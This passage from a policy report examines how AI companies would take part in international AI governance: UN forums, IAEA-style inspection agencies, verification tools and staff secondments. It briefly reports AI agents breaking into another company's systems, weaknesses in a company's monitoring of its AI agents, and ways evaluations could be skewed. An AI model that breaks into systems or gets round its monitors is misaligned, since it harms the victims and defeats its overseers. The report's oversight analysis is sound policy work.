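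Governments must take the earlier summaries and "contributions from other stakeholders" into account. The resolution doesn't require them to publish those contributions, reply to them or explain why they rejected one. It also doesn't specify whether companies may watch the talks or see drafts. The common understandings won't bind anyone, but a government could cite them later to support a national law.

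An American company would normally ask its own government to argue its case. That may not work here because, as Aneja and Gupta point out, the United States stayed away from the first Dialogue or kept to its margins. The company could turn to other governments, especially those that want its data centres, but outsiders would find that influence much harder to follow than a speech in the plenary.

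The Council of Europe's negotiation of its AI convention is the closest precedent. Companies, campaigners and academics were observers on the committee responsible for the treaty and could comment at its full meetings. A smaller group, open only to the EU and states that might sign, drafted the text. Natorski noted that the United States had asked for this arrangement.

Excluding observers from the drafting kept out companies' representatives but not governments that shared their preferences, so companies did not necessarily lose by it. The treaty's final text, which opened for signature in September 2024, lets each state decide whether to apply the main obligations directly to private companies or to address the risks they pose through other measures. Many campaigners had wanted the same obligations for companies and public authorities. The exclusion also left campaigners unable to see who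 had argued for what.

### Guests of the Security Council

Company executives have also addressed the UN Security Council, whose 15 member states deal with threats to international peace. Under rule 39 of its provisional rules of procedure, the Council can invite anyone it considers competent to give it information. At the Council's first meeting on AI, in July 2023, Jack Clark of Anthropic told members that the world could not leave AI development to private companies alone. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic spoke to the Council, also as invited guests.

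Neither company had a speaker on the Dialogue's first-day programme or in its safety session, so the Council seems to have drawn more senior people from frontier companies than the Dialogue did. The invitation itself is probably part of the Council's attraction, because its members choose a few guests, whereas more than 1,000 organisations competed for short slots at the Dialogue.

A chief executive can make promises that a researcher or a trade association can't. The UN also publishes an official word-for-word record of the Council's public meetings, which makes it easier to hold a company to what its chief executive said there. The Dialogue's transcripts are machine-generated and unofficial.

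A guest invited under the Security Council's rule 39 has no duty to answer a member's question or hand over test results. The Council can impose obligations on states, so it could compel a company to share data only through a government. The United States and China could each veto a resolution that affected their own companies.

### Who can afford to come

Large companies can easily afford to send staff to Geneva, but smaller organisations have to find money for flights and hotels, and many of their staff also need visas. Linda Bonyo, who co-chaired the human rights session, spoke of civil society groups with few resources and of Africans who had struggled to get visas, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Respecting, protecting and promoting human rights*.

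Geetha Raju of the Centre for Responsible AI in India was due to speak at the safety session about reporting AI incidents, but could not get a visa at short notice. A colleague delivered the statement and told the room why Raju was absent. The civil society coalitions have asked the organisers to help with visas and to settle any changes to panels at least two weeks ahead.

The UN's main answer is travel support. For the first session, the joint secretariat chose participants from developing countries after a global call, and donors provided money or help in kind. The UN names the ASEAN Foundation, two German political foundations and Slovakia's foreign ministry as donors, but no AI company so far. Having the secretariat choose the recipients is a sensible safeguard in case an AI company contributes, since the company could otherwise pay for sympathetic participants to attend.

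The UN's FAQ doesn't include the number of people supported or the amount donated, so it is unclear how far the scheme narrowed the gap. Paying for flights also doesn't help people whose visas haven't arrived. Online consultations and written submissions cost much less than travel, and they are probably why so many contributions came from Africa and Asia.

Few frontier AI companies spoke at the Dialogue. They could afford to, but they have easier ways to reach governments. Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, described the G7 summit in June as a table set for heads of state and technology chief executives while the rest of the world looked on. Executives from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft also sit on the Global Commission, which met the day after the Dialogue. An executive who can talk to a president in person has little need for a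 three-minute speech in Geneva, but that speech may be a small Nairobi legal charity's only chance that year to put a complaint to a roomful of ministers.

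## Companies in proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency

The Dialogue relies on companies to answer questions voluntarily, but an agency modelled on the IAEA could, in principle, send inspectors. Three OpenAI leaders proposed such an agency in 2023, and the company suggested several more international bodies in 2026, most with vaguer or weaker powers. Its proposals rarely specify whether companies would have seats. Nuclear companies have no seats on the IAEA's governing board.

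### How the IAEA treats nuclear companies

Thirty-five states, each with one vote, govern the IAEA through its Board of Governors. The outgoing Board designates 13 of them, mainly those with the most advanced nuclear technology in the world or in their region, and the full membership elects the other 22. If an AI agency copied the rule about advanced technology, the United States and China would probably always have seats, largely because of what their companies had built.

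The IAEA inspects nuclear companies but makes its agreements with states, and the companies answer only to their own governments. After a state signs, its government requires operators to count their nuclear material, keep records and let inspectors in. Operators usually report to a national authority, which reports to the IAEA. Inspectors then visit and compare the records with what they find. If the figures don't match and the state can't explain why, the IAEA's Board can declare the state in breach of its agreement and report it to the Security Council.

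Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons accept IAEA inspection of all their nuclear material. The five nuclear-weapon states that the treaty recognises, including the United States and China, instead offer the IAEA a list of civilian facilities it may choose to inspect. Most frontier AI companies are American or Chinese, so an AI agency that copied these terms exactly would have its weakest inspection rights in the two countries with the most to inspect.

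Industry is more involved in the IAEA's safety standards, which cover subjects such as reactor design and the transport of radioactive material. Specialists draft each standard, committees of national representatives review it, and governments comment on it. The Board approves the most important standards, and each country decides whether to make them law. Nuclear companies can advise on the standards but have no vote on them. Industry groups such as the World Nuclear Association attend the committees as observers, and the Director General's advisory group on nuclear safety includes people from the industry.

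### OpenAI's proposal of 2023

In *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI argued that the world would eventually need something like the IAEA for the most advanced AI. This body would cover any project above a threshold of capability or resources such as computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and limit how they deployed their models. Developers of much weaker models would be exempt.

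OpenAI would have been one of the first companies subject to inspection. Companies would first voluntarily adopt some of what the agency might one day require, and individual countries would follow. The three men did not describe the authority's board, so it is unclear whether companies would have had any formal say. The companies' early example could still have had considerable influence, because the agency would probably have started from existing industry practice when writing its first rules.

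Inspectors would depend more on companies if the threshold were based on what a model can do rather than on computing power. They can estimate computing power by counting chips and reading electricity meters, but finding out what a model can do requires testing it, and its developer usually knows best how to do that.

### Four institutions from the same year

Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, described four possible institutions and the problems each would face. Companies have a different part in each one:

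| Institution | Its job | What companies would do |
|---|---|---|
| **Commission on Frontier AI** | Assess the benefits and risks of advanced AI, as the IPCC does for climate change | Possibly supply experts |
| **Advanced AI Governance Organization** | Set safety standards, help countries apply them and perhaps check compliance | Follow the standards; perhaps help with the checks, through industry groups |
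| **Frontier AI Collaborative** | Give more countries access to advanced AI | Sell or develop AI for it as partners |
| **AI Safety Project** | Run large-scale research on making AI safe | Provide models and share researchers |

Of the bodies Ho and colleagues describe, the Advanced AI Governance Organization is the closest to the IAEA. They give several ways it could monitor compliance. The least intrusive is self-reporting, as under the Paris climate agreement. It could also check whether countries have good rules and enforce them, as the UN's civil aviation agency does. The most intrusive option includes finding and inspecting large data centres, and is the only one that would regularly bring international inspectors to companies' sites.

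Ho and colleagues call this organization "intergovernmental or multi-stakeholder" without choosing between the two, which leaves open whether companies would have votes. States would normally hold all the votes in an intergovernmental body, but a multi-stakeholder one could give some to OpenAI or Google. Ho and colleagues also don't propose a number of seats.

To get countries to join, the proposals suggest that states could refuse to import AI from countries the organization had not certified, much as they keep out flights from countries without certified aviation rules. A company that wanted to sell abroad would then have a reason to lobby its own government to accept inspections.

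Five of the 11 authors had ties to companies that the organization might inspect. Lewis Ho, Joslyn Barnhart and Allan Dafoe worked at Google DeepMind, Miles Brundage worked at OpenAI, and Gillian Hadfield was a contractor for OpenAI. The first page lists these ties. The other six authors included Yoshua Bengio and Robert Trager, who later co-wrote the Oxford proposal.

An author protecting an employer would probably not have raised import bans and data centre inspections. The paper is less careful about companies' influence on the Commission on Frontier AI. Ho and colleagues want a clear buffer between the Commission's experts and policymakers who serve their states' interests, but they propose no similar buffer against companies. They also want experts who work at the cutting edge of the technology, many of whom work for companies.

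The AI Safety Project would need the companies' cooperation most, because its researchers would work on the companies' models. Ho and colleagues expect companies to resist, since anyone with enough access could copy a model or learn how to rebuild it. They suggest giving researchers only the access each task requires. Researchers designing safety tests can often use a model through the same kind of connection as customers, while those studying its inner workings need the model itself but could often use an older, less sensitive one.

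### What OpenAI proposed in 2026

At the AI Impact Summit in India in February 2026, Altman again said he expected the world to need "something like an IAEA" for AI, one that could respond rapidly to change, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026).

Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, suggested a US-led body that would include China and could resemble the IAEA. He made the suggestion on 13 May, hours before President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Beijing. The body could be built by connecting the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, with other countries' AI safety institutes.

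Those institutes are mostly government bodies, so companies would have no obvious seat, and Lehane is not reported to have asked for one. He also wanted the United States to require government researchers to evaluate the most advanced models, which they could do in a classified setting. Together, these ideas would have the US government inspect OpenAI, while the international body would receive only the information that the government passed on. White House officials had earlier indicated they would reject worldwide governance of AI.

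Companies asked for a larger role in June, when their leaders joined heads of government for lunch at the G7 summit in France. The executives discussed Altman's idea of an international forum to set standards for advanced models, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026). According to Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), the companies wanted governments to share certain oversight responsibilities with them. That goes beyond consultation, because the companies would help judge themselves and their competitors. The Brookings commentary recommended accepting the offer provided that governments and civil society helped set the standards and that those standards were enforceable.

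Altman described the forum in the *Financial Times* on 1 July. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), it would bring together government representatives, independent technical experts and others, which could mean company executives, campaigners or both. Altman wanted the forum to act as a "governance mechanism over the labs" and to guard against commercial pressure to race. According to the summary line in Techmeme's *Sam Altman proposes a "US-led international forum" to establish AI standards*, labs develop the technology but elected representatives must make the rules. This suggests that companies would not vote, which is hard to reconcile with the request for shared oversight two weeks earlier.

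The forum would also make AI available to the countries and companies that followed its rules. The IAEA similarly promotes civilian nuclear technology while checking that nobody diverts it to weapons. But OpenAI sells the product that Altman's forum would help distribute. A company with a seat could influence which customers and competitors qualified for access.

### The September coalition

On 21 September, two days before Altman addressed the Security Council, OpenAI called on the United States to lead a coalition on AI standards. Its *Building standards for the next phase of AI* covers linking national and international standards, common measurements and incident reports. *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (Constantin, 2026) gives the fullest account of what companies would do. CAISI and national industry bodies would run the work, building on the safety institutes of ten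 other countries, including Britain, Japan, India and Kenya. They would consult independent experts, academics and developers of open and closed models.

Companies would therefore be consulted, and they might also be represented through the industry bodies. Constantin doesn't give a number of company seats or a procedure for resolving disagreements between a safety institute and an industry body. OpenAI wants the standards not to favour particular companies, countries or business models. This is a sensible aim, but it doesn't determine who would write the standards.

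Much of the plan concerns AI that takes over more of the work of developing its successors. The standards might cover how to measure the share of a company's research that AI does without people, and which automated work should trigger immediate human review. They might also include a common scale for incident severity. OpenAI wants the scale to cover failures during testing as well as after release (Curi, 2026, *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track*). Outsiders can see very little of any of this, so the standards would depend on companies supplying accurate figures.

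The September plan resembles the IAEA's work on safety standards much more than its inspections. OpenAI stressed that the standards would not be licences or compulsory reviews before release, and that each government would decide whether to make them law. The authority that OpenAI's leaders proposed in 2023 could have inspected a company and restricted its models. OpenAI may have softened its proposal to suit a White House that dislikes global governance, to avoid inspections, or for both reasons.

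That same week, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission went further, calling for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). A few days earlier, a candidate for UN Secretary-General had called for AI regulation like that for nuclear weapons (Digital Journal, *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons*, 2026).

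A company can influence an international body without having a seat on it if the country in charge already shares the company's views. *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the United States was exploring a possible AI hotline with China when OpenAI published its plan. Curi expected industry recommendations to heavily influence the US approach to those talks. In a US-led body, the United States could present OpenAI's ideas as its own position, and other members would have trouble tracing them to OpenAI.

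OpenAI's latest statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, is more ambitious about limits on AI. In it, Altman and Brockman favour limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people and offer a starting point for shared safety standards. OpenAI has also promised to develop voluntary standards with other frontier labs, with or without government support, which would put companies in charge of at least the first version. Separately, it would push for compatible international approaches to deciding when AI development should slow or stop.

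### Five companies' positions

In *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*, Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026) compared the main policy statements of five companies in November. Most of the statements concern national rules, but an international agency would probably have to work through national regulators, as the IAEA does.

| Company | Who would check its models | International arrangements in the comparison |
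|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | A new agency that could test a model and block its release | A standards body that could slow or pause releases; possible agreements with China |
| **OpenAI** | CAISI; no position on whether it could block a release | None listed |
| **Google** | A body that industry funds and government supervises, to which developers certify their own models; audit firms, once a year | None listed |
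| **Microsoft** | A regulator that licenses models and the data centres that train them | None listed |
| **Meta** | No review before release; the government would get partly trained models and technical staff during training | Not addressed |

Anthropic's plan comes closest to the 2023 idea of an authority with power over companies. It includes a possible treaty with China to slow AI self-improvement, similar to the American–Soviet arms talks of the Cold War. It also gives the most detail on keeping outside assessors independent, for example by assigning them to companies at random. Random assignment would have changed how Claude Mythos Preview was tested, since Anthropic chose that model's outside testers.

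Google's plan would give industry the most control over how models are checked. Developers would certify their own models, and auditors would at first check only whether a company had followed its own stated process. If the United States adopted this plan and then joined an international network of national bodies like the one Lehane suggested, the industry would be paying for the network's American member.

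The comparison understates what OpenAI and Microsoft have proposed internationally. Pielemeier and colleagues relied on OpenAI's general policy agenda and an essay about state and federal law, and on a 2023 Microsoft document. In October 2023, Microsoft also invited specialists to its campus to discuss the IAEA and several similar institutions, and the next year it published their case studies with its own conclusions.

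Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) treats deciding what an international system has to do as more useful than searching for the best analogy. It describes industry standards as the first layer of AI governance, on which national regulation and international agreements both build. Under this scheme, companies would help write the standards that underlie agreements between states but would have no vote on the agreements themselves.

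Natasha Crampton signed the report's foreword as Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer while serving on the Advisory Body in her personal capacity. The report mentions both roles, but she was advising the UN on international AI institutions in the same months that Microsoft published its own views on them under her name.

### What developers would have to declare

The most detailed recent design is in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026), which looks for an AI version of each of 24 tools that the IAEA uses to judge whether states are keeping their nuclear commitments. Krawec rates them on technical difficulty, the cooperation they would require, who would support them, and how soon they could be introduced. The paper takes no side on whether to create an "IAEA for AI", but it is unusually specific about what developers would do.

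Some tools would require no cooperation from developers. The IAEA keeps a database of news reports, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts about nuclear activity. Software adds new items twice a day, and analysts check them by hand. Independent researchers could build a public AI version without permission from any company or state, and Krawec considers this highly feasible. The database would probably miss anything a company had kept secret.

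States can voluntarily tell the IAEA more than their agreements require, such as extra trade data, and can report more often. AI developers could likewise volunteer reports on cases of misuse, outside audits and the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. They already publish some of this in system cards. Krawec gives voluntary reporting a medium rating because it depends on companies' consent, and suggests that the threat of new laws might make them more willing.

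Compulsory declarations are rated the hardest to introduce because they would have to go to an international authority with the power to demand them, and none exists. A nuclear facility has to list all its material by type, quantity, form and location. Krawec's AI version is a confidential "hardware inventory report" in which a developer or data centre operator lists its chips, servers, storage, networking and cooling equipment.

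Developers have no seats in this design, but they supply information that the authority checks. Krawec also proposes that companies send their hardware reports directly to the authority, whereas nuclear operators normally report through their states. This would stop governments from filtering the reports, but few are likely to give an international body that much power over their companies.

### Can inspectors check software?

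In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, published by the British think tank Chatham House in 2023, Afina and Lewis argued that nuclear-style inspection depends on physical materials that AI doesn't have. A nuclear bomb requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, so a country that can't get either can't build one. Both materials leave measurable traces, so a routine inspection can expose secret work. AI is mostly software that people can copy and that has many everyday uses. Afina and Lewis concluded that it would be difficult, if not impossible, to contain.

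Training an AI model can take heavy investment and powerful supercomputers, which Ho and colleagues think gives inspectors something to look for. A few countries dominate the supply of advanced chips, and large training runs need large data centres. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) likewise argues that developers can work under limits that others can verify and independently audit.

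Chips are a less permanent bottleneck than uranium. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of reaching a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, matching a model that cost $100 million to train would cost $10 million two years later and $1 million after four. An agency that watched only the largest data centres might catch the first dangerous model of its kind but miss later ones trained in smaller data centres.

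Chatham House's objection is therefore strongest for models that anyone can download. It is much weaker for an unreleased model, which is stored on computers that a known company owns or rents. Inspectors could visit those computers if the law let them.

Afina and Lewis also argued, in June 2023, that there was no hard evidence of a catastrophic risk from AI, but that claim has dated. Anthropic's warning about the cyber risks of its Mythos model unsettled White House AI policy, as Claims Journal notes, and AI agents from OpenAI have broken into another company's systems. Neither case proves a threat to humanity's survival, but governments regulate many technologies whose risks are much smaller than that.

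Afina and Lewis instead suggested overseeing AI products the way the US Food and Drug Administration oversees medicines, with staged releases, audits and risk assessments, alongside an international body like the IPCC. The drug comparison resolves their objection about materials. Drug regulators still depend on companies, which run most trials of their own drugs, but regulators can demand the data and keep a drug off the market until they get it.

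### Would the major powers enforce it?

*Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024), published by Lawfare, a site on law and national security, considers what happens after inspectors find a violation. The IAEA can't punish anyone, but it can report violations to its member states and the UN Security Council, which then decide what to do.

Iran is Wasil's main example. Whistleblowers revealed a secret nuclear programme, inspectors confirmed that Iran had broken its commitments, and the Security Council imposed sanctions. Iran later agreed to limit its programme and accept extensive inspections. The United States left that agreement in 2018 and restored its own sanctions, which greatly weakened the deal. Wasil found a similar weakness in the agency that inspects for chemical weapons and oversees chemical companies. The agency suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021, but Russia used its position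 on the Security Council to protect Syria from stronger measures.

This problem would be worse for an AI agency because so many frontier AI companies are in one country. If the United States withdrew, inspectors could lose their legal right to visit OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at once. Under an agreement between states, the companies would have no say in this, whether they welcomed it or regretted it.

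Wasil nevertheless thinks that international inspectors are valuable, because governments need trustworthy information even when they disagree about how to respond. An agreement could also be temporary, lasting a few decades while researchers learn how to build advanced AI safely. Ho and colleagues add that a smaller group of like-minded countries could start without the rest, although the others might be harder to recruit later.

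According to Wasil, governments could create the IAEA because they agreed that nuclear weapons were a global threat. In 2024 they had no such agreement about AI. The call by 21 countries in September 2026 suggests that they have moved closer to one, but an AI agency would most need the United States and China.

### Inspectors who depend on the inspected

Afina and Lewis wrote mainly about materials, and Wasil about states. For companies' role, the most important difference between nuclear technology and AI is who owns it. Governments built the first nuclear weapons and many of the first reactors, so the IAEA's members had their own nuclear scientists when it opened in 1957. Private firms build most frontier AI models, and governments have far fewer people who have trained one.

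An AI company's claims about its models are harder to verify than a nuclear operator's claims about its uranium. If an operator declares 500 kilograms of uranium, an inspector can weigh it, take a sample and compare the result with the operator's books. If an AI company declares that its unreleased model can't break into a well-defended network, an inspector can set the model that task, but the result depends on the instructions, the time allowed and the tools the model can use. If the model fails, either it lacks the ability or the inspector set up the test badly, and the company's own staff are best placed to tell which.

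A company also has a legitimate reason to limit inspectors' access to its model. The access they need for a thorough test could let a thief copy the model, and a stolen model could be as dangerous as one the company released carelessly. But a company with something to hide could give the same reason, and an inspector without technical knowledge would struggle to tell whether the security concern was real.

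Nuclear inspectors depend on operators too, since they start with the operators' own records. Krawec attributes the IAEA's success to comparing those records with the agency's measurements and with information from elsewhere. An AI agency could do some of this by comparing a company's hardware report with chip sales and electricity bills, and its safety claims with independent tests. Whistleblowers could help, as they did in Iran, and Anthropic and OpenAI support a law to protect them across the industry, according to Pielemeier and colleagues. These checks would work better for finding a hidden data centre than for judging what a model can do.

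The agency would therefore need people who have built or tested frontier models. Ho and colleagues worry that an international research project would draw safety researchers away from the companies, where they may be most useful. They suggest letting researchers hold posts at both. That could work for a laboratory, but an inspector who held both posts would be paid by a company under inspection.

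## Company staff on loan to international bodies

An agency short of engineers could borrow them from companies on secondment for a year or two. International organisations have borrowed staff for decades, mostly from governments. The UN accepts staff lent free of charge only in exceptional cases, the IAEA uses such staff for technical work, and the World Health Organization (WHO) refuses secondments from private companies. Almost nobody has proposed company secondments for AI bodies. An agency that inspects companies is usually safer hiring people who have already left the industry.

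### How a loan works

A secondment is an agreement between the employee, the employer and the host organisation. According to WHO's staff manual, the employer bears the full cost. It can either keep paying the employee directly or send WHO the money, plus 13% for overheads, and WHO then pays the employee.

An employee on loan to WHO follows its staff rules, and their employer must guarantee them a right to return. Where possible, the employer proposes at least three candidates and WHO chooses one. The employee can't act as WHO's contact with their own employer. WHO publicly discloses each loan from a non-government body and its reasons for accepting it.

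The UN, the IAEA and WHO differ mainly in whom they borrow from and what they let borrowed staff do:

| | UN free staff | IAEA cost-free experts | WHO secondments |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who can lend** | A government or "other entity" | States, and in some cases institutions | Governments, universities, foundations and non-profit groups |
| **Who pays** | The lender | Usually the lender, directly or through the IAEA | The lender, directly or through WHO |
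| **Length** | Up to a year at first, for specialised work | Up to three or seven years, depending on the contract | Up to five years, or two if the lender is not a government |
| **Work that borrowed staff can't do** | Supervise most UN staff | Manage, make policy or take decisions, under the main type of contract | Manage, or approve norms and standards |

### Free staff at the UN

*Gratis personnel* (1999), an instruction to UN departments, sets out the UN's main rules on staff loaned for free. Departments can accept these staff for very specialised work that nobody in the organisation can do. They can also accept them for urgent work on a new task while the General Assembly decides on the task's budget, so a new UN body on AI could start with loaned staff. Departments can't use them to fill ordinary posts.

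"Other entity" might include a company, since the instruction doesn't define the term. But a department that needs staff on free loan must ask all member states to suggest people, so a company engineer would probably need a government's nomination. American companies could find this hard to get while their government opposes a UN role in governing AI.

Staff on loan have the same legal status as the Panel's members, "experts on mission". They take instructions only from the UN. Even after they leave, they can't share or use its unpublished information without written permission. If they break the rules, the UN can end the loan or bar them from its buildings, but these penalties would have little effect on an engineer who had already returned to a company.

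Staff on loan can't take a post in the UN Secretariat for six months after the loan ends. The head of a UN body can't waive this rule, according to the United Nations' *Restrictions on use*. The rule presumably stops lenders from using loans to get their people into permanent jobs. The instruction sets no waiting period before someone returns to their employer.

The United Nations' *Gratis Personnel* separately allows governments and other outside sources to lend staff for technical cooperation, which is practical help for countries. A company engineer might use this route to teach officials how to test an AI product, but it doesn't suit an engineer who would assess or inspect the industry.

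### The IAEA's cost-free experts

The IAEA borrows specialists it can't find among its staff or afford from its regular budget. It calls them "cost-free experts", although they are cost-free only to the agency. Under the main arrangement, type A, a state gives the IAEA the money to employ the expert, according to the IAEA's *Cost-Free Experts* (2019). Under type B the state pays the expert directly, and under type C the two share the cost.

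The type of contract also determines what the expert can see. Only type A experts can read the confidential information that the IAEA collects through its nuclear inspections. They are under the Director General's authority and can't take instructions from anyone outside the agency. An AI agency could copy this rule and bar anyone a company still pays directly from reading inspection files.

The United States sponsored more than 170 of these experts between 1977 and 2004, according to the Subgroup on Safeguards Technical Support's *Cost-Free Experts* (2004), a US policy document. It recruited many of them through its national laboratories and supported as many as 28 at once. Their work included instruments, software and training. They couldn't serve as inspectors, but they could join inspections as technical experts.

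That exception would matter more for AI, because a model's test result is harder to interpret than the weight of a uranium sample. The technical expert accompanying the inspector would often decide what a failed test meant.

The IAEA's experience shows that an inspection agency can use borrowed specialists for decades, but it is weaker evidence for borrowing them from companies. The IAEA usually borrows from states. A state may want to protect its own nuclear industry, but it doesn't compete with the other operators under inspection to sell reactors.

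### WHO's ban on company staff

WHO's member states ruled out secondments from private companies in the *Framework of engagement with non-State actors* (2016). The ban also covers business associations, state-owned firms that act like private ones, and groups that depend too closely on commercial sponsors. If an AI agency adopted a ban with the same scope, it couldn't borrow staff from a trade association or from an institute under a company's control.

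The states were most worried about WHO's work on policies, norms and standards, which can affect what companies are able to sell. But the ban may have changed little. Intellectual Property Watch's *Unease Over Seconded Philanthropic Foundation Staff To Top Management At WHO* (2015) reports that WHO had 37 secondments from outside government between 2012 and 2015, and that the data showed none directly from a company.

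The states asked WHO to keep staff on loan from other lenders, such as foundations, out of "managerial and/or sensitive positions". WHO's staff manual is narrower and bars them only from managerial jobs and from approving norms and standards. They could apparently still draft a standard as long as somebody else approved it. In an AI body, that would leave a large gap, because few people would know enough to challenge a technical draft.

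Despite the ban, WHO can in exceptional cases give an unpaid consultant's contract to someone who stays on an outside employer's payroll. The employer can be a "non-State actor", a term that includes companies in WHO's framework. The consultant must stop working for the employer, take no instructions from it and declare their interests, and WHO must check the employer. These contracts normally last up to six months, or 11 with special approval.

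Third World Network's *WHO Secretariat bypasses FENSA restrictions on private sector secondments* (2020) argues that WHO got around its limits on company secondments through a contract with a firm called Preva Group. WHO valued the contract at $415,000. The Gates Foundation was paying for the work, so the firm wasn't giving WHO free labour to gain influence. But the case shows how an organisation can ban one kind of contract and get much the same help through another. A ban at an AI agency would need to cover everyone who works there while an AI company pays them, whatever their contract is called.

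### Few proposals for AI

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI wanted to staff its proposed UN AI office partly through secondments, but only from within the UN. It named the ITU, UNESCO, the UN's human rights office and several others as possible sources of staff. The office would "engage" companies and consult them on new issues, but the body's report doesn't suggest borrowing their staff. The report also proposes a fellowship programme that would send promising people to work in universities or technology companies. These fellows wouldn't have worked for the company beforehand, though some might hope for a job there afterwards.

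No proposal from 2025 or 2026 appears to involve lending company engineers to an international AI body or to the network of national AI safety institutes. Meta's idea of giving a national government technical staff during training comes closest, but Pielemeier and colleagues don't say in their summary whether those staff would take orders from the government.

Recent proposals mostly involve sending outsiders into AI companies rather than lending out company staff. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends placing independent evaluators inside the companies, with much the same access as employees. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents, and found weaknesses the company hadn't known about. Later that year, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent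 six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host such evaluators.

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, proposed in August 2026 that the US government's testing centre, CAISI, place staff in frontier AI companies. It also wants national AI institutes to work together on ways of verifying what companies and countries do, but it doesn't propose that companies lend staff for that work.

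An evaluator placed inside a company can see unpublished results that an engineer on loan from the company would have to keep secret. But the evaluator must already know how to test a frontier model, which is the skill an agency would borrow an engineer for.

### A year at an inspection agency

Suppose Marta, the scientist who tests her company's models for hacking ability, spends 12 months on loan to an international agency that inspects her company and three of its rivals. While there, she designs a test of whether a model can break into a well-defended network. Two months after she returns to her old job, the agency's inspectors come to her company and use that test.

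The agency could start by paying the loaned employee from a pooled fund that several governments and companies pay into. Her employer then couldn't stop her salary during the loan or reward her with a bonus, and the agency wouldn't owe one company for her work. WHO's system of passing the employer's money through its own payroll doesn't achieve this, because the money still comes from the employer.

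But Marta may own shares in her company, and she still expects to return to it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that lead auditors hold no shares in the company they audit and that other people on the audit disclose theirs. Holding no shares is harder for someone on loan, who may have been promised shares she can't yet sell.

The fund would also have to match Marta's salary, because she would depend on her company again if it made up the difference. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) reports that senior technical staff at the EU's AI Office earn $52,000 to $109,000 a year, while leading AI companies pay comparable experts in Europe at least $241,000, not counting shares. On the AI Office's scale, Marta would lose at least $132,000 over the year.

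If an employee on loan to the agency were barred from work on her own company or its rivals, she couldn't go easy on her colleagues or read a competitor's secret results. She also couldn't take part in any inspection, since the agency inspects only her company and three rivals. She could still design tests and train inspectors.

Marta's test would still apply to her own company. She knows which tasks its model does suspiciously well, and she could leave them out without anyone noticing. She might also do this unintentionally, because she is used to her employer's way of testing. The agency could reduce this risk by having someone else choose the final tasks after she leaves, but that person would need to know nearly as much as she does.

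**Confidentiality** rules would forbid an employee on loan to take documents home or tell colleagues at her company how a rival scored. The UN's version lasts for life. But she would still remember what she learned. If she knows that inspectors give a model only ten attempts at each task, she can steer her team's preparations without revealing anything, and the agency would struggle to prove it. The agency could limit the damage by showing her only what she needs for her work there.

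The last safeguard is a **waiting period**, during which Marta would stay away from the models that the agency inspects. Charnock and colleagues point out that nuclear regulators, bank supervisors and auditors already have such rules. A waiting period makes it less tempting to soften a finding in the hope of a job, but it does less in Marta's case because her job is guaranteed after the wait.

A waiting period would still give her knowledge time to go out of date. If she waited a year, the agency would probably have replaced her hardest tasks before she returned to testing, though its general methods would change more slowly. Someone would also have to pay her while she waited, and if her company did, it would have a reason to find her useful work.

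With all four safeguards in place, Marta could train inspectors and build testing software with little risk. But she couldn't take part in judging a frontier company's results, which is probably the work the agency would need her for most.

### Hiring people who have left

An agency could instead hire engineers who have resigned from AI companies. They have no guaranteed job to return to, and the agency can require them to sell their shares as a condition of employment. They can also stay long enough to train others, whereas an agency using one-year loans must replace its experts annually.

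Britain's AI Security Institute shows that this can work. Its roughly 100 staff come from tech companies, universities and the intelligence agencies, and they have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have tested, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The institute pays $126,000 to $175,000 for senior technical roles, much more than the EU's AI Office pays but far less than the companies do.

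Higher pay would be affordable for a small team. METR offers up to $340,000 for technical roles, so ten engineers at that rate would cost $3.4 million a year, about 4% of the $84 million annual budget the Institute for Progress wants for CAISI. Higher pay might be harder to arrange at an international agency, because its members would have to agree to pay some engineers much more than other staff.

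Former employees bring risks too. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) warns that auditors can lose their independence if they check controls they recently helped to design. An international body should therefore keep new recruits off inspections of their former company for a time. They could inspect its rivals sooner, since they would no longer work for a competitor.

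They may also hope to return to the industry, and a waiting period works better for them than for Marta because no company is holding a job open for them. But engineers may refuse to join an agency if doing so keeps them out of the industry for a year afterwards. The agency would also have to use inspections to keep their knowledge of unreleased models current.

Loans are better suited to short jobs away from the inspections, such as repairing a piece of testing software that only a few people understand. The UN already requires its departments to reconsider at each new budget whether to keep borrowing a specialist or recruit one. Testing frontier models would be permanent work for an AI agency, so it should recruit people to do it.

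## Membership and votes for companies

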